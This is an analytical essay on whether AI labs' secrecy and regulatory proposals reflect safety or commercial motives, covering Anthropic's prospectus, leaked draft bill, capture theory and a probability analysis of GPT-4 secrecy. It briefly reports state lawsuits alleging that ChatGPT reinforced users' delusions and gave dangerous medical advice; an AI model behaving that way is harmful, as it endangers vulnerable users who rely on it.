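Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's filing was. Nolan calls its list of risks perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company trying to go public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Nolan is comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz is comparing the filing with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, which is much stronger than telling investors that AI "could pose" such a risk.

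The alternative to Mowshowitz's reading is that lawyers write prospectuses defensively. He agrees that most of any S-1 is boilerplate, and the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. But the law doesn't set the length of these lists. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, and 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

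Defensive drafting explains why Anthropic promised nothing specific, since a company that promises a sacrifice and doesn't make it may be sued. It explains less well why the S-1 played down the possibility of a sacrifice. If Anthropic's managers expected to hold back models at great expense, cautious lawyers would have wanted a prominent warning, because shareholders can sue over a cost the company failed to mention. Perhaps the managers thought the general warnings were enough, or expected no large sacrifice when they filed. Five weeks later, Anthropic postponed its next training run. Either the S-1 had understated what the managers were prepared to do, or they became more willing to do it after the share sale.

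### What researchers expect labs to do

Researchers who speak anonymously have less reason to repeat a company's official position. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and most of the others were academics. The interviewers asked whether labs would release models able to speed up AI research or keep them for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

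| Reason to keep the models internal | Interviews in which it came up | Motive it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing them would help competitors | 12 | Commercial |
| Computing power is scarce, and worth more when the lab uses it for its own research | 10 | Commercial |
| Security, including fear that others would misuse or copy them | 6 | Either |

One researcher illustrated the argument about computing with a guess that $100,000 worth might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a lab would be worse off selling that computing to customers for less than $1 million. A lab that reasons this way withholds its model because it has a better use for its chips, not to keep the model secret, but outsiders could easily mistake this for caution.

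Field and colleagues' security category includes the fear that rivals would distil a released model, and the quotation they use to illustrate the category is about cost and distillation. Counting all six interviews as evidence of a safety motive would therefore overstate that motive. Even with all six counted, the safety motive appears less often in the table than the commercial one.

But the researchers were making predictions, not describing decisions they had watched managers make. The counts show how many people raised a reason, and people will often raise a reason that is easy to think of, whether or not it would decide the matter. The sample was also unusual, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers found ten of them through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. The prediction has held up well, as OpenAI and Anthropic have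 since kept stronger systems unreleased. But the staff who spoke to Axios about those systems were worried about danger, which only a few of the people interviewed in 2025 had expected to be the reason.

Ten interviewees argued the opposite, that labs need revenue and must show investors growth. One startup founder said people overrate the chance that labs will keep models secret, because holding one back is expensive.

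### Employees who leave

Until 2024, many former OpenAI employees could not safely repeat what managers had said in meetings. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to agree never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

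Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the threat to do so, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

Concern about misuse can't explain OpenAI's ban on criticism, because its confidentiality agreements already covered dangerous technical details. The ban additionally covered only remarks such as "the company broke its promises", which don't help a criminal. It could have been a lawyer's habit, since many American companies put such clauses in severance agreements. In July 2024 Anthropic's McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's past agreements also contained them, said they conflicted with its mission, and promised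 not to enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. At both companies, the silence of former staff before mid-2024 is almost no evidence that they had nothing to report.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because those laws protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried them involved no lawbreaking. They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after that had failed. They agreed that companies could keep protecting trade secrets.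 Safety staff can therefore accept commercial secrecy and still object to how companies use it.

California's SB 53 has since given some protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. The law protects reports to the authorities or within the company but not to newspapers, so the public will usually learn of a complaint only if an official acts on it.

Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Others told the magazine that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. Publishing such findings is embarrassing but harmless, so hiding them would point to a commercial motive. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied to staff that the company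 should discuss hard subjects, but that as a leading developer it also had to take responsibility for outcomes. That is a better reason to publish a solution along with the bad news than to withhold the news.

NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic before his equity vested and had warned that AI could kill everyone. Giving up the shares makes his sincerity hard to doubt and suggests that at least some of the fear inside Anthropic is real. The company itself told investors that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization". But Coxon's departure doesn't show what motivates the managers who stayed and who decide what Anthropic publishes.

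Former employees who speak about a lab are not a fair sample. Those who are angry or frightened are more likely to speak, those who think the lab behaves well have little reason to, and those who still own shares have a reason not to.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They also say the chatbot reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that prosecutors described a reckless pursuit of profit. Florida had filed a similar suit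 in June. Texas has also sued, and its attorney general claims that OpenAI put market dominance ahead of safety, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

OpenAI says it has worked with experts to improve ChatGPT, has added protections for younger users, and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court has tested the allegations.

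Critics of lab secrecy usually accuse labs of exaggerating danger, while the states accuse OpenAI of playing it down. Both accusations could be true. A lab that cared only about profit would have reason to stress the risk of bioweapons, which justifies keeping its methods secret, and to say little about the risk to lonely teenagers, which might put off parents. But a lab might also do this because it sincerely believes the first risk is large and the second is small.

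A complaint carries less weight than testimony, because a lawyer who wants to win wrote it and most of it is unsworn. Attorneys general in these states are elected, and a popular case against a famous company helps them even if they lose. The breadth of their demands also suggests that they want more than truthful advertising. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), one demand would restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

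The documents that the lawsuits may bring out will be more useful as evidence than the complaints. If OpenAI's researchers had measured a harm to young users before the company advertised ChatGPT as suitable for them, and managers then decided not to publish the result, that would be strong evidence of a commercial motive. If the researchers had looked and found little, the states' case would be much weaker. OpenAI could settle before any of this became public, but a settlement could still require it to release the documents. When 46 states settled with the big American cigarette companies in 1998, they made the companies put millions of pages of internal documents online.

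## The charge that safety talk is a bid for protective regulation

The states suing OpenAI want courts to impose rules on it. Labs also ask governments for rules, and some critics think they do so to keep competitors out. If the critics are right, warning about AI both excuses a lab's secrecy and wins it a regulatory moat, meaning legal requirements that established firms can meet and smaller rivals cannot.

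### What the accusers say

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators check that they had. Within a week David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Donald Trump's former AI czar, replied: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." He added that if the labs insisted on their own rules, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

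The commentator Erick Erickson, who quoted Sacks in a column for Townhall, made the economic argument: "Audits are fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot." Liability, he wrote, grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic real money, and Amodei didn't mention it in his essay. Erickson also thought the rules would hurt Meta, whose free models were catching up with the best closed ones. He disclosed that Claude had written nearly all of the column at his request. Claude's authorship isn't evidence against Anthropic, since a chatbot can build a case from whatever material its user asks it to gather.

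Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), an article on the small site Auton AI News, quotes his complaint that the proposals would let "market-dominant" labs "define the rules and safety standards". *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he called the risks real but said solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry.

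The accusers have interests too, though that is no reason to dismiss their arguments. Cohere competes with Anthropic and OpenAI for business customers, and Sacks makes his living from technology investments.

### Capture theory, and bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain the regulation they want, and that it mainly benefits them. A rule that keeps out new competitors may be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each customer a few cents, so the firms lobby for it and the customers don't bother to oppose it. Erickson's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

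Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, supposedly to protect the roads. Trucks competed with railways mostly on short journeys, and he found that states where rail journeys were short tended to set stricter limits. He learned more by looking at the rules and whom they hurt than he could have from speeches supporting them.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how sincere and self-interested people can support the same rule. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was sinful. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted the same laws because the laws closed the legal shops. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument for the laws, and the bootleggers profited from them. A lab may support a safety law out of sincere concern or out of self-interest,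 or its researchers may have the first motive and its executives the second.

The two groups tend to differ over details. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler examined American rules that made new power stations remove a share of the sulphur from their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists supported the rules, but so did eastern mining interests, whose high-sulphur coal would otherwise have lost business to cleaner western coal. Someone who cared only about clean air would have let power stations switch coal if that was cheaper.

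In AI, the detail to watch is how a proposal treats open weights. Labs that sell access to closed models already keep their weights private, so a ban on open weights would not restrict them and would remove competitors that charge nothing. An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. Open-weight developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers, and after they objected the legislature limited the duty to copies the developer controls. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. A lab that fears misuse might have wanted the original wording for that reason, and the same fact led critics to suspect it of wanting to shut out competitors.

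A law can also require a company to keep its trade secrets. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants strong security for model weights and "algorithmic secrets", and a crackdown on distillation. These measures would keep dangerous abilities from spreading and would also spare Anthropic from having to explain why it hides its methods.

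### What each motive predicts

| Part of the rule | A lab that wants a moat | A lab that wants safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Supports audits or licences for everyone | Exempts firms that can't build dangerous models |
| Its own conduct | Supports what it already does and rivals don't | Also supports rules that would stop its own plans |
| Liability | Offers to accept audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits | Accepts liability as well as audits |
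| Disclosure | Wants to choose its auditors and control what they publish | Accepts inspectors it didn't choose, and lets them see its secrets |
| Open weights | Supports a ban however weak the model | Supports limits only on models that add to the danger |

A lab might also just want to be left alone. A company that wants regulation to protect it from competitors needs the rules to be burdensome, so lobbying against a rule is evidence against that motive. But it isn't evidence of concern for safety, and accusations of regulatory capture often blur the difference between wanting protective rules and wanting to be left alone.

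Erickson's point about fixed costs is right as far as it goes. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year:

$200 million ÷ $68 billion ≈ 0.3 percent of revenue

The same audit bill would be 40 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. A smaller company would buy a smaller audit, though some of the cost would be fixed. A start-up that the law exempts would pay nothing, so whether audits protect Anthropic from start-ups depends on which companies the law exempts.

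### What the labs lobbied for

| Bill | What it required or proposed | What labs and their allies did |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2023 negotiations) | Strict duties for "high-risk" AI | OpenAI argued in private that general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk |
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Safety plans and audits for models costing over $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic sought changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs; Elon Musk supported it |
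| California SB 53 (2025, law) | Published safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the governor to let labs meet state rules by following the EU Code or a federal testing agreement |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, law) | Safety plans and incident reports | An Anthropic co-founder criticised an early version; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final one; a political fund backed by investors attacked its sponsor |
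| California SB 813 (2025) | Private bodies could certify labs, and certification would help a lab defend itself in court | Its main backer was Fathom, a non-profit; frontier labs left little public record |
| California AB 1405 (2025) | AI auditors would register with the state and follow rules of conduct | Frontier labs left little public record |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026, law) | Independent audits for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic's draft federal bill would override it |

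In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. The next month, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act. OpenAI had written to them in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in risky ways. OpenAI's two positions don't contradict each other, since Altman was talking about future models far stronger than GPT-3, though together they can look like an attempt to gain a reputation for caution without the work of complying with regulation. If OpenAI had wanted European rules to keep out smaller competitors, it should have welcomed the high-risk label, because small developers would have found its requirements much harder to meet.

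The moat theory fits SB 1047 even less well. The bill's $100 million threshold exempted nearly every start-up, and the richest labs could best afford to comply, yet most of them fought it. OpenAI said that Congress rather than the states should regulate these risks, and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Musk supported the bill even though his company xAI was training models large enough to fall under it.

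Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 also partly answer Erickson's complaint that the company wants inspection without liability. In them, Anthropic asked California to drop penalties for companies that had not yet caused harm and to rely more on holding them responsible after a catastrophe, which put liability ahead of inspection. These changes would also have left the state with less power over Anthropic until something went badly wrong.

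Anthropic's support for SB 53 is much weaker evidence of a safety motive. In its endorsement, Anthropic said that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier labs already followed, while exempting start-ups that "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The law therefore required little new work from Anthropic and didn't protect it from small firms, but it did require more of large rivals that published less, such as xAI. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs". A lab sincerely concerned about safety would also want the least careful companies to be made to catch up, so the endorsement fits a safety motive and a commercial one about equally well.

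An Illinois bill tested labs' attitudes to liability more directly. In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would protect frontier developers from lawsuits over disasters their models helped cause, including mass deaths, if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Publishing reports in exchange for protection from lawsuits is close to what the table predicts of a lab that puts its own interests first. OpenAI could reply that clear rules make companies more willing to publish, but that argument equally supports clear rules that don't limit lawsuits.

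### The opponents of regulation

A leaked draft of a Trump executive order, reported in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, blamed laws such as SB 53 on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". But among the large labs only Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 outright, and far more of the industry's money backed opponents of such laws. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. It chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as an early target. Meta started its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

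These opponents say they are defending small companies and American progress, and their motives deserve the same test as the labs'. A group that wanted only to protect start-ups would ask for an exemption and drop its opposition once it got one. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and SB 315 applies only to developers above that threshold, but the campaign against state AI laws went on. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI as well as in start-ups, and Meta is well above that threshold.

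The investors' better argument is that many start-ups build on free models from large companies, so a rule that made Meta stop publishing weights would hurt firms the law exempts. Start-ups may also expect legislators to lower the threshold later. Sincere opponents would say which clauses threaten open models and propose changes to them, as some did with SB 1047's shutdown rule.

Large companies also use the fixed-cost argument against state laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of a trade association for big technology firms, said inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. Erickson gives the same reason for distrusting federal audits. The cost is real in both cases, but each side mentions it only when it supports the outcome they prefer.

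### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Labs seldom publish the text they want legislators to pass, and Anthropic hadn't written this draft for publication, so it is better evidence than the company's essays of what the company would accept.

The draft follows a framework that Anthropic published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that a company falls under the framework only if its models are very large and its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Start-ups would therefore be exempt, which counts against Erickson's version of the charge. Covered companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents.

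The bill's critics were more concerned with enforcement. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could stop one independently. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department.

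Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Can certify themselves |
| Later rules | The government can write them | The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
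| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them | Overrides them, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Lab security, escaped models and automated AI research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

Under the draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

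Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He was still one of the draft's kinder critics, calling it "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Three months earlier, in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the Great American AI Act the best federal plan yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

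Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, defended the draft in a post. He said it translated the June framework into legal language at the request of policymakers and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. According to him, some members of Congress would not pass any bill that left the states free to regulate, and the draft preserved state law on liability, whistleblowers and child protection. He said the danger threshold came from California law, and that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He promised to revise the passages on state law, and said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down.

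In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. Cimino had compared the power to halt a model with the law on workplace hazards. Mowshowitz pointed out that under that law the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the company. He thought an agency should be able to stop a dangerous AI model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. To him, Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first.

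Mowshowitz had given a more specific explanation in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, writing that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The company had reason to be afraid. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The Pentagon had also blacklisted the company. Bullock accepted that someone who took safety seriously might still not trust this administration with emergency powers.

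Distrust of the administration explains why the draft set such a high bar for the Commerce Department. But it doesn't explain why state courts should lose the power to suspend a model, since Trump doesn't control them, or why evaluators should need no licence. Cimino's point about getting votes might explain the limit on state courts but not the lack of licensing, while a wish to avoid burdens explains all three provisions.

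The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's public position. Bores pointed out that in its June framework, Anthropic had told Congress not to override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. By that standard, he argued, the draft shouldn't have overridden any state law. The draft was an early proposal, so Anthropic had no need to make concessions in it, even if it can say that a compromise is always weaker than an opening position.

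The draft is therefore poor evidence for Sacks's theory and fairly good evidence for Stigler's. It would not have kept start-ups out, but it would have given every large lab a light federal rule and protection from stricter state rules.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei has publicly asked for progressively more regulation. In the essay that accompanied the June framework, he wrote that transparency laws had earlier "felt like all that was possible", and that recent evidence of AI's power now justified more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares and fighting the Pentagon in court, while Congress was negotiating over state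 AI laws. On TNW's reading, Anthropic was trying to shape a debate that was going ahead without it.

The September essay added embedded evaluators and coordination between companies, and a second essay on November 30 set out five principles for legislation:

- Labs would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
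- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Every frontier lab would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- A lab would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- An agency would control the pace of progress across the industry by holding back models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards.

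These principles fit a safety motive much better than the October draft does. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes them as close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model before it existed and without showing imminent danger. A waiting period would also hurt the lab with the best model most. Altman and Brockman published their own essay hours later, and Parekh notes that it named no government enforcer. OpenAI's version would therefore be much easier for a lab to abandon.

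Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei as saying in the November essay that complying with AI rules should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. This closes the gap Erickson found in the September essay, but it is a modest concession because American law already holds most companies to that standard. A lab could bind itself further by accepting strict liability, under which it would pay for certain harms even if it had been careful.

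On state law, the November essay reversed the October draft. Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly set a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or the earlier draft may never have reflected Amodei's view. But the election had also changed what the company could get. In October, a Republican Congress might have passed a bill that overrode state laws. By late November, Democrats were about to control both houses, and asking for the same bill would have gained Anthropic little. The text Anthropic gives the new Congress in January will be more informative than the essay, especially on whether evaluators could still certify themselves.

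Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) renewed the charge of regulatory capture the day after the essay, arguing that regulation would rest on institutions run by Anthropic's friends and investors. The people who own and fund these organisations do overlap, as critics of METR have said, but under the second principle the government would do the testing or license the testers. That would give Anthropic less control over its inspectors than it has now.

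Others accuse the labs of asking for too little. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that the companies' talk served to "dissipate and redirect" the public's will to act, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams nevertheless found Amodei's plan more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Amodei says that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic's commercial interest could explain that position, but so could his stated belief that authoritarian states would otherwise develop powerful AI first.

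### The request for antitrust relief

Amodei's September essay also asked the government to mediate between the companies or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Mills). Without either, a pact to slow down might break antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

The labs would need an antitrust waiver only to make agreements among themselves, not to lobby. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, competitors have been free to campaign together for a law, even one that would hurt other firms.

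Such an agreement could be profitable even if nobody cared about safety. Suppose two labs each earn 15 and spend 10 racing each other, for a profit of 5. If both slow down, each might keep its share of customers, still earn 15 and spend only 6, for a profit of 9. Either lab would lose customers by slowing down alone. Amodei wrote that coordination would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel could want an agreement for that reason, and so could a lab that sincerely wants to slow down but can't afford to do it alone. Amodei's request is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of lab Anthropic is.

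The terms of a pact between labs would be more informative. A lab that wanted only safety should accept government officials in the room, published records, an expiry date and a seat for smaller companies, and should agree not to discuss prices or customers. A cartel would want privacy and control over who could join. Amodei moved some way towards the first kind of arrangement by offering government mediation as one option. His November proposal goes further, because companies that obey an agency's limits don't need a pact with each other.

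Other plans leave the companies with more control. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would let AI labs share information about threats, including distillation. Its sponsors say the law against price-fixing would still apply. Anthropic and OpenAI have a direct commercial interest in stopping distillation, besides any safety interest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry self-regulator modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Altman and Musk praised the idea. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also reportedly plan to start a standards body by early 2027.

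Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, told the Associated Press in September that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency. Instead, they were promising to write their own audit rules and pick their own evaluators. Anthropic's November principles address his objection on paper, but a standards body controlled by three large labs would not. Gomez's charge would be much weaker if smaller companies and open-weight developers could vote in that body, and much stronger if its first standard were one that only a closed model could meet.

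## Two cases put through every test

Two decisions by AI labs left enough evidence to apply all five tests. In March 2023 OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4, though it sold the model to anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users.

In the tables, "safety was needed" means the lab would have decided differently had it feared no harm, and "commercial interest was enough" means it would have decided the same. Both cases start from even odds between the two. The probabilities are judgements, and readers who disagree can put in their own.

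### OpenAI's silence about GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's scores on dozens of exams and described some of its risks, but explained only in outline how OpenAI had built it. GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware and computing used to train it, and further details of the data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

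OpenAI therefore admitted a commercial motive from the first day. What remains in doubt is whether the safety motive made any difference.

The next day Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for the decision (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, and many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become a bigger reason as models made it easier to cause great harm. Fortune (2023) got much the same answer, that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment".

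Some of what OpenAI hid would hardly have helped anyone do harm. OpenAI published graphs to show that it could predict a large model's performance from smaller ones, trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. But the graphs give computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 used. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) describes an attempt to work out GPT-4's size from one of these graphs. The result was about 17 trillion parameters on one assumption about the model's design and about 1.1 trillion on another. Knowing which was closer would have been useful to a competitor planning its own model.

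MIRI's worry about speeding up AI could still be a safety reason to hide such figures. But openness also has safety benefits. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told The Verge that people need to know what data a model learned from to judge where it won't work, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. Sutskever accepted that letting more people study models had "merit". A lab that cared only about safety would have had to weigh that benefit against the risk, and might have published at least the less sensitive figures.

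OpenAI may also have hidden the training data because it feared copyright suits. Sutskever said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for pretty much the same reason as the parameter count, which he said was mainly competition. He didn't reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material. His silence fits a fear of suits, but hardly anyone could vouch for every page in a huge collection of web text, and a lawyer would have advised him not to try.

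OpenAI did poorly on the confidence test, but not badly enough for us to learn much from the result. It gave some academic institutions access to its systems, but using a model is very different from seeing how it was made. It also planned to show further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It named neither the advisers nor a date, so it could have carried out the plan privately or dropped it without outsiders noticing. Even a kept promise would prove little, because a lab gives up so little by sharing in confidence.

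Secrecy also did OpenAI little harm, since few customers were likely to leave over a missing parameter count. It did annoy researchers, some of whom joked that OpenAI should change its name. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, thought the decision set a bad precedent but said OpenAI had every right to make it as a business.

The profit test gives a little more evidence. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, and a breakdown of its training data. In 2023, during the race that ChatGPT had set off, it withheld such details about GPT-4. GPT-4 was both more dangerous and more valuable than GPT-3, so the change fits both motives, but a model's size matters much less for misuse than for competition.

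OpenAI's commercial reason for hiding GPT-4's design should have weakened with time. A year after the launch, Altman said the model "kind of sucks" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*). By January 2025 open models had caught up with it. In his Reddit discussion that month, Altman favoured publishing more of OpenAI's research, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead* adds that a new approach wasn't a top priority.

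That August OpenAI published the weights and design of gpt-oss-120b, which reasons better than GPT-4, so OpenAI very probably no longer thought GPT-4's size too dangerous to reveal. It still doesn't appear to have published the size, but by 2025 it may have had no reason to. The table leaves this out because it is poor evidence of why OpenAI withheld the size in 2023.

| Test | What OpenAI did | Probability if safety was needed | Probability if commercial interest was enough | Likelihood ratio |
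|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Hid size, hardware and computing along with its methods | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Confidence | Let researchers use its systems and planned to show third parties more | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Cost | Lost some goodwill among researchers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Profit | Published GPT-3's size, then hid GPT-4's once it had more rivals | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Private statements | Its chief scientist ranked competition above safety | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

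Sutskever's remarks were public, but they belong in the last row because they went against OpenAI's interest in looking careful. A chief scientist would probably have mentioned safety worries first if they had decided the matter. The two interviews count as one observation. The probability in the safety column is above zero because a less pressing reason can still be the deciding one.

Multiplying the ratios gives the odds:

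0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.094

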